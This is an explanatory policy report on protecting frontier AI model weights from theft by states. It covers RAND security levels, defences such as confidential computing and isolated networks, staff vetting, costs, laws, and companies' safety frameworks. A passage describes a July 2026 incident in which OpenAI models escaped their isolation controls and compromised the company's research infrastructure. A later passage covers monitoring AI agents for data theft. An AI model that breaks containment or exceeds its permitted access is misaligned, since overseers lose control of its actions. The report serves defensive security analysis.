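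AI may also let defenders rule out some flaws altogether. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such a proof covers every case within its stated conditions, so it gives much stronger assurance than testing. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

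But each proof covers only a particular property under particular conditions. One of them shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't rule out a misconfigured library, a faulty chip or a dishonest administrator.

Of the 29 methods in RAND's table that an OC5 attacker would probably manage, about seven depend mainly on software flaws. By this rough count, proofs that software is correct could eventually remove those seven. Most of the other 22 involve people, suppliers, buildings, stolen passwords or careless copying.

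Timing also favours the attacker for now. An attacker can use a newly discovered flaw immediately, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and install it without breaking anything. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. At the time, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

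By late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but it said that none of the weaknesses the attackers were exploiting were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI was making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is worse news for a company that neglects the basics than for one that has already fixed its ordinary weaknesses.

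Over a longer period, AI could come to favor defenders. A company that keeps its weights in one small, carefully designed system could have AI examine that system exhaustively before any attacker sees it. AI would be less useful to a company whose weights sit on a sprawling network that hundreds of people change every day. On balance, AI has probably raised the chance of a successful theft over the next year or two, and its effect by 2029 depends heavily on whether companies rebuild their systems in time.

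### Could a weaker state do it too?

The strongest attackers RAND describes have large teams with rare skills, and AI can now supply some of that skill cheaply. North Korea shows that a poor state can become a serious hacking power if it makes this a priority. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. With capable AI, a state might need far less money and far fewer trained people.

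The NCSC's observations suggest that this has begun among weaker attackers, since it attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access. But it says the tools used in these attacks offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get, so weaker attackers appear so far to be carrying out more of the same kinds of attack.

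A downloaded AI model can't give an attacker everything a leading power has. An OC5 attacker would probably manage 16 more of RAND's attack methods than an OC3 attacker, but only about six of those depend mainly on hacking skill. The rest require resources such as physical access, recruited staff, intercepted communications or leverage over suppliers. An intelligence service can take decades to build these capabilities.

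Six more methods could still be enough if a company's weakest point is digital. The workshop's prediction would come true if any state succeeded, so each additional capable state makes it more likely. If two states each had a 3 per cent chance of stealing a model per year, the chance that at least one would succeed within three years would be 17 per cent. With five such states, it would be 37 per cent.

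That illustration probably exaggerates the effect, because most of the newcomers would have less reason than China or Russia to try. The risk would grow more if hacking required so few resources that a weaker state attacked many companies at once and took whatever it found.

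## What would it take to stop a state, and could companies do it alone?

To keep out a leading intelligence service, a company would have to change its chips, buildings and hiring as well as its software. RAND lists the minimum measures it thinks each security level needs, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The lists are guidance for security teams, and no one certifies compliance with them. The table shows the main requirements of the top three levels.

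| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Store weights centrally; let staff use them only through software that resists copying | Isolate the storage; cap the output rate in hardware | Cut the weights off from the outside world, except those in use for customers |
| Hardware | Keep separate devices for weights | Use confidential computing where available; use special hardware for every outside connection | Prove key components correct; block leaks through timing or emissions |
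| Networks | Enforce access rules automatically on all devices | Reduce the ways that systems holding weights can communicate | Use a completely isolated network |
| Staff vetting | Run an insider threat programme | Test employees' integrity occasionally; vet investors too | Match the protection governments give Top Secret material; protect key staff from threats |
| Physical sites | Guard or lock sites at all times; sweep for intruders and hidden devices | Add guards; log all access; ban personal devices near the weights | Supervise everyone; inspect devices routinely |
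| Suppliers | Hold suppliers to the company's own standard | Run only approved software with a verifiable origin | Make critical parts in-house or buy them from an extremely reliable source |
| Testing | Hire an elite outside team and show it the design and code | Use testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies; try to steal the weights | Search for unknown flaws before attackers find them |

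RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state with a stock of zero-days can expect to get through any single layer. If it had a 70 per cent chance of beating each one, it would get through two layers 49 per cent of the time, four 24 per cent and eight 6 per cent. But these figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off five of the eight, the attacker in effect faces four barriers, the administrator and the three remaining layers.

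The most detailed plan for SL5 so far is a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

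### Fewer people and fewer copies

Most people who work with a model don't need to be able to copy it. A researcher testing it needs only its answers, and one fine-tuning it needs to submit examples and see the result. A company can give both software that lets them do this but has no command for exporting the model.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Restricted software makes the cut less disruptive by letting hundreds of researchers keep using a model while only a handful can access the weights themselves.

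Those few could still include a spy, so Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve any critical operation on the weights. If 0.5 per cent of staff (1 in 200) are compromised, as Dean assumed, two people chosen independently would both be compromised only 1 time in 40,000. A patient intelligence service could try to recruit two people who often work together, but companies can make that harder by rotating the pairs.

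Every laptop or backup that holds a model's weights is another place to steal them from. RAND treats gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other defences.

### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. On an ordinary server, someone who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

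1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it records what software it is running and signs the record with its key.
3. The company's systems check the record, and send the chip what it needs to decrypt the weights only if they recognise both the chip and the software.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the server can't read, and encrypts any secret data again before letting it out.

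An intruder who took over the server, or a dishonest administrator, would then find only encrypted data. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology wasn't ready for production use.

Nearly two years later, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips still fell short of SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on the server's main processor, which an attacker could also target. Suppliers also exclude physical attacks from their security promises, which is a serious gap if the thief can bribe a technician.

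Checking the software isn't enough either, because an attacker could combine permitted operations to get data out. The draft suggests either approving whole sequences of operations or allowing only larger blocks of code checked in advance. Both would give researchers less freedom to experiment.

### Hardware that won't give up the weights

Banks keep their most important encryption keys in sealed devices called hardware security modules. The device uses a key on request but has no command to reveal it, and it may erase the key if someone opens the case. RAND recommends developing something similar for AI that would take in questions and give out answers while keeping the weights inside.

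A frontier model is harder to seal than a cryptographic key because it fills terabytes and runs on many chips at once, so the seal has to cover all those chips and the cables between them. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to encrypt everything they send one another. They also want tamper protection for the parts of each chip that handle unencrypted weights, possibly including automatic erasure.

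Chip designers have to include these features before manufacturing starts. An AI company that asks for them after a chip is on sale must wait for a later generation, which can take years. The company also has to trust the factory, because an attacker who alters a chip during production can install a backdoor that bypasses every other defence.

### Isolated networks

The draft standard puts one isolated network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet, and staff and AI models use it to write code and run experiments. The weights are stored in smaller "weight enclaves" within it. Only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively.

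A physical device limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so a thief who defeated every other defence would still need a long time to copy the model. The limit interferes less with the company's own work if the company sends out less data. For example, it could release a model's answer without the step-by-step reasoning, or have the model send out a short experimental plan for weaker models to carry out.

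This design would make work at the company much less convenient. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and staff have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. The company must also screen all incoming data for hidden attacks, such as training examples that an enemy has planted to corrupt the model. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably against a sophisticated adversary.

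The public also can't reach any part of the network, so a company couldn't sell access to a model from inside it. Thiergart said in *Security* in 2025 that it was an open question whether a company could keep running its models at all under SL5. The draft is meant for a company close to automating AI research, whose best models are worth more doing research internally than serving customers.

Despite that limitation, the isolated network would protect unreleased models, which are the ones a state most wants. After release, the company would have to put copies on less secure servers, but those copies would be worth less to a thief.

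### Rooms and people

Staff would access the isolated network from rooms built like the ones governments use for their most secret intelligence. These rooms have no wireless devices, no windows unless safety rules require them, and double doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. The racks holding the weights need shielding that cuts radio emissions by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold drop in power, because a state may be able to extract information from the signals computers give off.

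Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter these rooms unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Top-level staff fill in a background form modelled on the US security clearance form, are interviewed, and repeat the screening every 13 months. They also accept closer monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. Many AI researchers would dislike working this way, and some would probably leave for a competitor that didn't require it.

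### How long would it take, and what would it cost?

In 2024 RAND said that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It didn't say this about SL3 or SL4, although SL4 may require a company to change how it sets up its data centres. RAND thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritised them. According to SecurityWeek, it thought the measures needed to protect against the most capable attackers could take five years, which would mean 2029.

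The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of adopting SL5, but doesn't expect all of them to adopt it permanently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a plan to let US companies switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It warns that on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI has begun to automate AI research.

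| Source | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Most of its urgent recommendations | About a year |
| SecurityWeek on RAND, 2024 | Measures against the most capable attackers | Could take five years |
| Dean, 2025 | From SL3 to SL5 as a top government priority | About 12 months |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | Preparing companies to adopt SL5 | By 2028 or 2029 (a goal) |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | Adopting SL5 once prepared | Within six months (a goal) |

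Dean's 12 months is the least reliable of these figures. It assumes AI is already superhuman at cybersecurity, and it rests partly on a poll of ten people. The Task Force's dates are its own targets, and projects of this size often finish late.

Cost estimates are even scarcer. Thiergart and colleagues don't give one. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centre itself. A large AI data centre can cost tens of billions without any special protection, so the added cost of security could be a modest share of the total.

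Slower research may hurt a company more than the direct cost of security. If SL5 made a company's researchers 20 per cent less productive, a ten-month project would take twelve and a half months. The best open models are only about four to ten months behind the closed ones, so that delay would be a serious loss. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

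### What the polls said about SL5

Of the 27 respondents at the November 2024 workshop, 17 (63 per cent) agreed that no AI company would "voluntarily and successfully" reach SL5 for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the US government assisted. Five were neutral and five disagreed.

The statement combines two conditions, so respondents should have disagreed if they thought a legal requirement would be enough without government help, or if they expected one unusually cautious company to manage alone. The majority is also less certain than the one that expected a theft. If the 27 were a random sample of experts, the share of all experts who agreed could be anywhere from about 44 to 78 per cent.

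Respondents were also sceptical about crash programmes. The third statement was that if, within the next six years, the US government made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget above $100 billion, achieving SL5 for an entire frontier AI project would take less than six months. Fifteen respondents (56 per cent) disagreed, six agreed and six were neutral. Respondents would have disagreed whether they expected it to take seven months or ten years, so the result gives little indication of how long SL5 would take.

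This is compatible with the Task Force's aim of adopting SL5 within six months, because the six months would begin only after companies had suitable buildings and chips. A government responding to an emergency might have neither, and more money can't do much to shorten the years it takes to design a new chip.

Dean's second poll took place on 23 January 2025, two days after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres. Ten participants gave a 41.5 per cent chance that the Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028.

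That now looks much too high, because only thirteen months remain and in March 2026 the Task Force was still unsure whether suitable chips would be available in time. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier companies and aiming for 2028, but a mock-up is far short of securing one of the world's largest computing clusters.

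The same ten people gave a 32.8 per cent chance that the US government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months of learning that China had stolen a model able to solve all 40 hacking problems in a test called Cybench. They gave a 46.9 per cent chance that the government would discover a theft within a month. Multiplying the two gives about a 15 per cent chance that a theft would lead to SL5 security within seven months.

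### What only governments can supply

Companies can buy or build most of what RAND lists for SL3 and SL4. According to *Security*, SL5 is the first level that requires industry and government to work together. RAND also expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

#### Intelligence and testing

An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service is targeting a particular company, engineer or supplier. The company has no lawful way to find this out for itself. Nevo proposes regular and emergency reports on threats to AI systems, and faster clearances so that more company staff can read them.

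Governments can also test defences realistically. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, break-ins and insiders' passwords. Commercial testers can't legally or practically do all of this. But the agencies would have to risk exposing some of their best methods. Nevo also acknowledges that the US government has been reluctant to share some of its anti-tampering technology.

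#### Vetting

A private employer can check court records and call references, but it can't search secret intelligence files for a candidate's contacts. Privacy and employment laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but they are unsure whether it would be enough.

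Ordinary security clearances aren't an easy substitute. Thiergart argues in *Security* that the process is too slow for AI companies, and that many of their key technical staff aren't US citizens and can't be replaced. Civilian nuclear power may be a better model. Nevo points to US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules as a precedent for legal exceptions that would let companies screen staff more thoroughly.

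Respondents to the January 2025 poll gave even odds of a spy in a carefully chosen US project, which suggests that government vetting has limits too. Government help would also give more officials and contractors some contact with the weights, so foreign services would have more people they could recruit.

#### Money

Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security because they suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily risks falling behind competitors that don't.

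Suppose a security measure costs $3 billion and lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, the measure is worth only $1 billion to the company, so the company won't pay for it. If the same theft would cost the country $100 billion, the measure is worth $10 billion to the country and would be justified even at three times the price.

A government could close that gap by paying or by making every company do the same. Nevo suggests small pilot facilities first, followed by government-owned SL5 data centres that companies help to run, much like the US national laboratories. Thiergart suggests rewards such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a certain security level.

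Companies might still do more than this argument implies. A developer that expects its next model to transform its business has a lot to lose from theft, and customers such as banks and armies may insist on strong security. But these incentives are more likely to lead companies to SL3 than to SL5, because few customers would notice the difference.

#### Deterrence

A company can make theft harder, but only a government can credibly threaten to punish another state. The earlier condition for a theft to be worthwhile, pV > c + dR, shows how company security and government threats work together.

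Threats of retaliation are a poor substitute for being able to detect a theft, because the less likely exposure is, the more retaliation has to cost the thief. In the earlier example of a model worth $3 billion to the thief, that cost had to exceed about $2.2 billion to deter an operation with a 30 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of exposure. If better security cuts the chance of success to 5 per cent, $350 million is enough. If security stays the same but the chance of exposure is only 10 per cent, the cost has to exceed $8.9 billion.

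A 2015 agreement between the US and China shows what deterrence might achieve. After the US threatened sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye later reported fewer Chinese intrusions, although the decline had begun in 2014. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

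The agreement also did not cover spying for national security, and a government could easily claim that stealing a frontier model served that purpose. The US would find it awkward to call such spying illegitimate, since its own agencies would like to examine rivals' models. The US might do better to announce specific penalties for stealing weights than to try to negotiate a ban.

### The 2026 agenda and who wrote it

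Specialists seem to agree that deterrence matters. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance. Confidential computing came fourth, partnerships between government and AI companies sixth, and a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth.

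In a separate ranking by cost-effectiveness rather than importance, a public collection of trusted security tools and guidance came first, followed by specifications for high-quality outside testing. Deterrence wasn't among the first six. It depends on a few senior officials, while many organisations could help to write guidance or test systems.

Several authors declared conflicts of interest. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing and assessments to AI companies and governments. Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded Irregular and own shares in it, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers read the disclosures and check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations.

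The conflicts of interest are a good reason to discount the high rankings for outside testing and for auditing AI companies, because both could directly expand Irregular's market. They matter less for the ranking of deterrence, which Irregular doesn't sell.

The field is also small. Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 study, wrote the proposal for an SL5 sprint and is a senior author of the agenda. Lahav worked on both the study and the agenda, and Omer Nevo contributed to the draft SL5 standard. The agreement among these documents that SL5 needs government help therefore partly reflects the judgement of the same people.

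### What the law requires in December 2026

No law in the US, the UK or the EU appears to explicitly require an AI company to be able to keep its model weights from a foreign state. Existing rules mostly require companies to have reasonable security, describe it or report when it fails.

#### United States

The clearest US rule is California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own framework. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by promising modest security and delivering it. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, is due to take effect in January 2027.

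Federal policy is less clear. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order in June created a voluntary framework for federal agencies to assess frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. By October, the administration had a framework that critics were calling a licensing system. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) notes that the government hadn't published it or said clearly which models it covers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it requires companies to guard their weights.

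Mills also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that its Mythos and Fable models needed export licences, and calls this the first direct use of export controls on model weights. The department had adopted a broader rule on weights in January 2025, but dropped it that May before companies had to comply. Export controls limit whom a company may share a model with, but they don't make it guard the model well, and a licence requirement won't stop a spy from stealing it.

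Congress has considered going further. Mills mentions an American AI Security Act, introduced in September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that no committee had taken up the FRONTIER Act as of August. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government has been a federal crime since 1996, but prosecution comes after the theft and rarely reaches an officer who stays abroad.

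#### European Union and United Kingdom

The EU imposes the broadest binding duty. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The duty covers US companies that offer such models in the EU. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

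The Act doesn't define "adequate". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they must name the attackers they intend to stop. The list must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state, which makes the standard close to SL3. Companies that sign the code also agree to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. The Act applies most clearly to models on the European market, so it may do less to protect an unreleased model on a server in Texas, which a state would want more than a released one.

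Britain appears to have no statute written for model weights. Its AI cybersecurity code of practice, published in January 2025, recommends that developers protect confidential weights proportionately, but it is voluntary. The National Security Act 2023 makes obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Prosecutors could use the act against an insider who handed over a model, but it doesn't require the company to make such theft difficult.

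## How well are companies protected now, and what have they promised?

The leading AI companies can probably stop most ordinary criminals, but probably not a state that makes a serious effort. Outsiders can't measure this directly, because companies would help attackers by describing their defences in full. The public has to rely on specialists' guesses, companies' statements and audits that mostly measure something else.

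### Estimates of present security

| Source | Date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | April 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2; Google perhaps at SL3 | An assumption about how many staff could reach the weights |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Most companies finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; a few perhaps starting on SL4; some much lower | Her own impression |
| Financial Times, relayed by Faisal | 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Security reviews |

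Dean thought the risk from insiders kept OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, since about 1,000 people at a leading company worked with the weights. He expected companies to stay there until 2026 and then reach SL3, mainly by restricting the fast connections out of their data centres. If the Financial Times report is right, they are roughly on that schedule.

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, so she had better access than most outsiders. But she said in *Security* that no company publishes its security level and that the estimate was her own. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, but expected this to become rarer.

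The estimates differ less than they seem to, because Dean's definitions of the levels are stricter than RAND's. A company's defences may also be too uneven to describe with a single number. For example, it might have excellent network security and still let hundreds of people copy the weights.

An accident in July 2026 gave outsiders a rare look at OpenAI's defences. The company admits in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models that broke into Hugging Face also got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the hack only a week later.

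The models started on OpenAI's own machines, as a malicious employee would. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so the incident suggests that OpenAI had not fully reached that level in July. This is only moderate evidence, because the models were unusually good at hacking and nobody has shown that they reached any weights. OpenAI has since rebuilt much of the affected infrastructure.

### What companies disclose and what auditors check

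OpenAI gives its fullest public description of weight security in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, logs access to them, and requires more than one person's approval. It also says it limits how fast staff can query a model's parameters, screens employees and contractors, and blocks most outgoing connections by default.

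These measures are sensible, and several match RAND's recommendations for SL3. But OpenAI gives no figures for how many people can approve access, how quickly data could leave or how often its testers break in. Two companies could truthfully publish this same list even if one were much easier to steal from.

Anthropic made a similar statement in May 2025, when it introduced its current set of protections, called ASL-3. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval and early limits on outgoing bandwidth. It also said the protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

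OpenAI cites two common independent audits. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company describes worked as described over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification confirms that a company manages information security systematically. Neither auditor tries to steal the weights with the skill and budget of an intelligence service. Microsoft's cloud services had passed both kinds of audit when Russian hackers spent weeks reading its executives' email.

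In a more useful test, an elite team would try to steal a company's model weights, and the company would publish how far the team got. OpenAI says it hires people to attack its systems, and in 2025 it promised to publish occasional summaries of its security audit findings. No frontier company appears to have published the results of a realistic attempt to steal its weights.

### The safety frameworks compared

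Most large developers have also published a safety framework, which ties protective measures to what their models can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that 11 developers' policies covered the security of model weights. The policies differ greatly in which attackers they are meant to stop.

The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which still appeared to be current in early December 2026. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe policies from 2025. All three have probably published newer versions to comply with California's SB 53, so details may have changed.

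| Company | What triggers stronger weight security | Attackers it aims to stop | Are states excluded? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Significant help to novices in making chemical or biological weapons | Criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders | Yes, if they specifically target Anthropic | Anthropic; an outside reviewer of its risk reports once models can automate AI research |
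| OpenAI (April 2025) | A "High" rating for biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | "External and internal adversaries" | Neither excluded nor named | An internal advisory group, executives and a board committee; outside auditors for security controls |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Set capability levels, each with a recommended RAND level | Depends on the level: SL2 for weapons and hacking, up to SL4 for automating AI research | Covered only at SL4 | Internal review bodies |
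| Meta (February 2025) | A "High" or "Critical" risk rating | Not specified | Not mentioned | Internal review |
| xAI (August 2025) | None; the same standard applies throughout | "A motivated non-state actor" | Yes, by implication | Internal risk owners |

None of the five companies makes a firm, unconditional promise to keep its weights from a state. Google DeepMind comes closest. It recommends SL4, which is meant to stop most routine state operations, but only for models that could fully automate AI research, and it presents its levels as advice for the whole industry. Meta's most serious rating calls for protection only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so Meta decides how much protection is practical.

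OpenAI's wording is harder to interpret because "external adversaries" could include Chinese intelligence or mean only criminals. The EU's code of practice requires more precision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for that code, discusses insiders but doesn't specify any class of outside attacker. OpenAI may have told the EU's AI Office more in private.

The frameworks also differ in how they treat hacking ability, one of the main reasons a state would want to steal a model. None of Anthropic's four capability thresholds is about hacking, so a better hacking model doesn't by itself oblige the company to guard its weights more closely. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy recommends only SL2 for a model that gives hackers substantial help. Of the three companies, only OpenAI has a special rule for extremely capable hacking models, and two of its models have now triggered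 it.

### Promises loosened and strengthened

Anthropic has loosened its commitments on state attackers twice. In May 2025, about a week before it introduced the ASL-3 standard, it dropped the standard's requirement to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. The standard therefore no longer covered one of the most likely ways for a state to steal a model.

The larger change came in February 2026. Under the previous version of its RSP, Anthropic would have needed security against "state-level adversaries" for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. In the new version, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for such models across the industry, but says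 it cannot commit to meeting this standard unilaterally.

Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on stopping "the world's best-resourced attackers". It also promises to log all critical AI development centrally and have AI search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. The logging could help catch a spy, but completing the research projects would not guarantee that a state couldn't steal the model's weights.

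Anthropic says it made the change because the risk to society depends on every developer. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. This argument is somewhat persuasive for theft, since a state that can't steal from one company can try another.

Suppose four companies have equally good models, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its weights to a state. The chance that at least one loses its weights is 34 per cent. If one company cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, that chance falls only to 29 per cent.

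The argument is much weaker when one company is ahead. If only Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, a thief can't get an equivalent from a competitor, so cutting Anthropic's risk from 10 to 2 per cent removes four fifths of the danger. A leading company is also responsible for how many of its own employees can copy a file, whatever its competitors do, although tighter security may slow the company down.

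Some of Anthropic's promises have become stronger. It now publishes risk reports, which explain how its models' abilities, the threats and its protections relate to each other. Once its models can automate AI research, at least one disinterested outside expert must review these reports. A review could expose weak reasoning about security, though a reviewer who reads a report learns less than a team that attacks the servers. Anthropic also says it will follow its recommendations for the whole industry if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

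OpenAI's commitments have changed less clearly. In the first version of its framework, in December 2023, OpenAI promised security suited to preventing theft of any model with "high" or "critical" risk. It also ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. The 2025 version lists security practices in much more detail but allows development of a "critical" model to continue once OpenAI has specified a suitable standard.

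The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor, but it doesn't need anyone outside the company to approve the decision.

### What OpenAI did when a model became "Critical"

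OpenAI rates a model Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive the rating, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has it too. The AI Security Institute's tests on a simulated company network support both ratings.

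The *Preparedness Framework* sets no standard for securing the weights of Critical models. For High models, it requires layered defences, strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring, supplier checks and outside audits. For Critical models, OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, pointed out that this left the response to Critical models unspecified.

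| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 18 August | Many Astra workloads and OpenAI's largest planned training run were still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating |
| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra |

In its August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was introducing "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" and pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, confirms that OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and tightened access to them. Work that didn't comply stayed paused until it met the rules.

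#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's slowdown was costly, but the company didn't stop all work on Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that some Astra training and testing already met the stricter requirements and could continue.

Whether that counts as a "halt" depends on what OpenAI had to specify first. The company could reasonably argue that its August security requirements were the Critical standard, and that it had never promised to publish one. It could also argue that the rating wasn't final until September, but this argument is weaker because OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

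The planned update is a clearer failure. On 18 August, when it already had a possibly Critical model, OpenAI was still describing changes to the framework as future work. It then released two Critical models, apparently without publishing a new version of the framework. So the company followed part of its plan, but outsiders have no written standard for judging the rest.

#### Is Astra safe from a state?

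OpenAI's public case for releasing Astra is mostly about dangers other than theft of the weights. *Path to Astra* (2026) names two routes to severe harm that OpenAI's safeguards must cover: malicious people using the model, and the model taking harmful actions by itself. It doesn't include theft, although most of the safeguards against those two routes wouldn't restrain someone with a stolen copy.

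OpenAI's evidence is similarly uneven. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no comparable number for weight security, such as how many people can decrypt a checkpoint.

Some of the measures against misbehaving models should also hinder thieves. OpenAI has arranged its research networks so that breaking into one workload shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. Its monitoring system looks for data theft by AI agents, among other things, and staff are supposed to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools.

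These defences would be less useful against an engineer with permission to handle the weights, because the monitoring is designed to watch AI agents. Encrypted checkpoints also have to be decrypted when the model runs. Astra's weights are probably better protected than those of earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't claim a RAND level for them. Its description would fit anything from a good SL2 to the beginnings of SL4.

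### Contractors, cloud providers and evaluators

A company can secure its own offices and still have a model stolen through a partner. The risk depends on whether the partner can access the model's weights or only use the model.

Contractors usually need only to use a model. Those who reached Claude Mythos Preview in April, for example, could not copy it. But a state with the same access could distil a secret model while looking like an ordinary worker. Contractors often work for several clients and may have weaker security than the AI company, which makes them an obvious first target for a spy.

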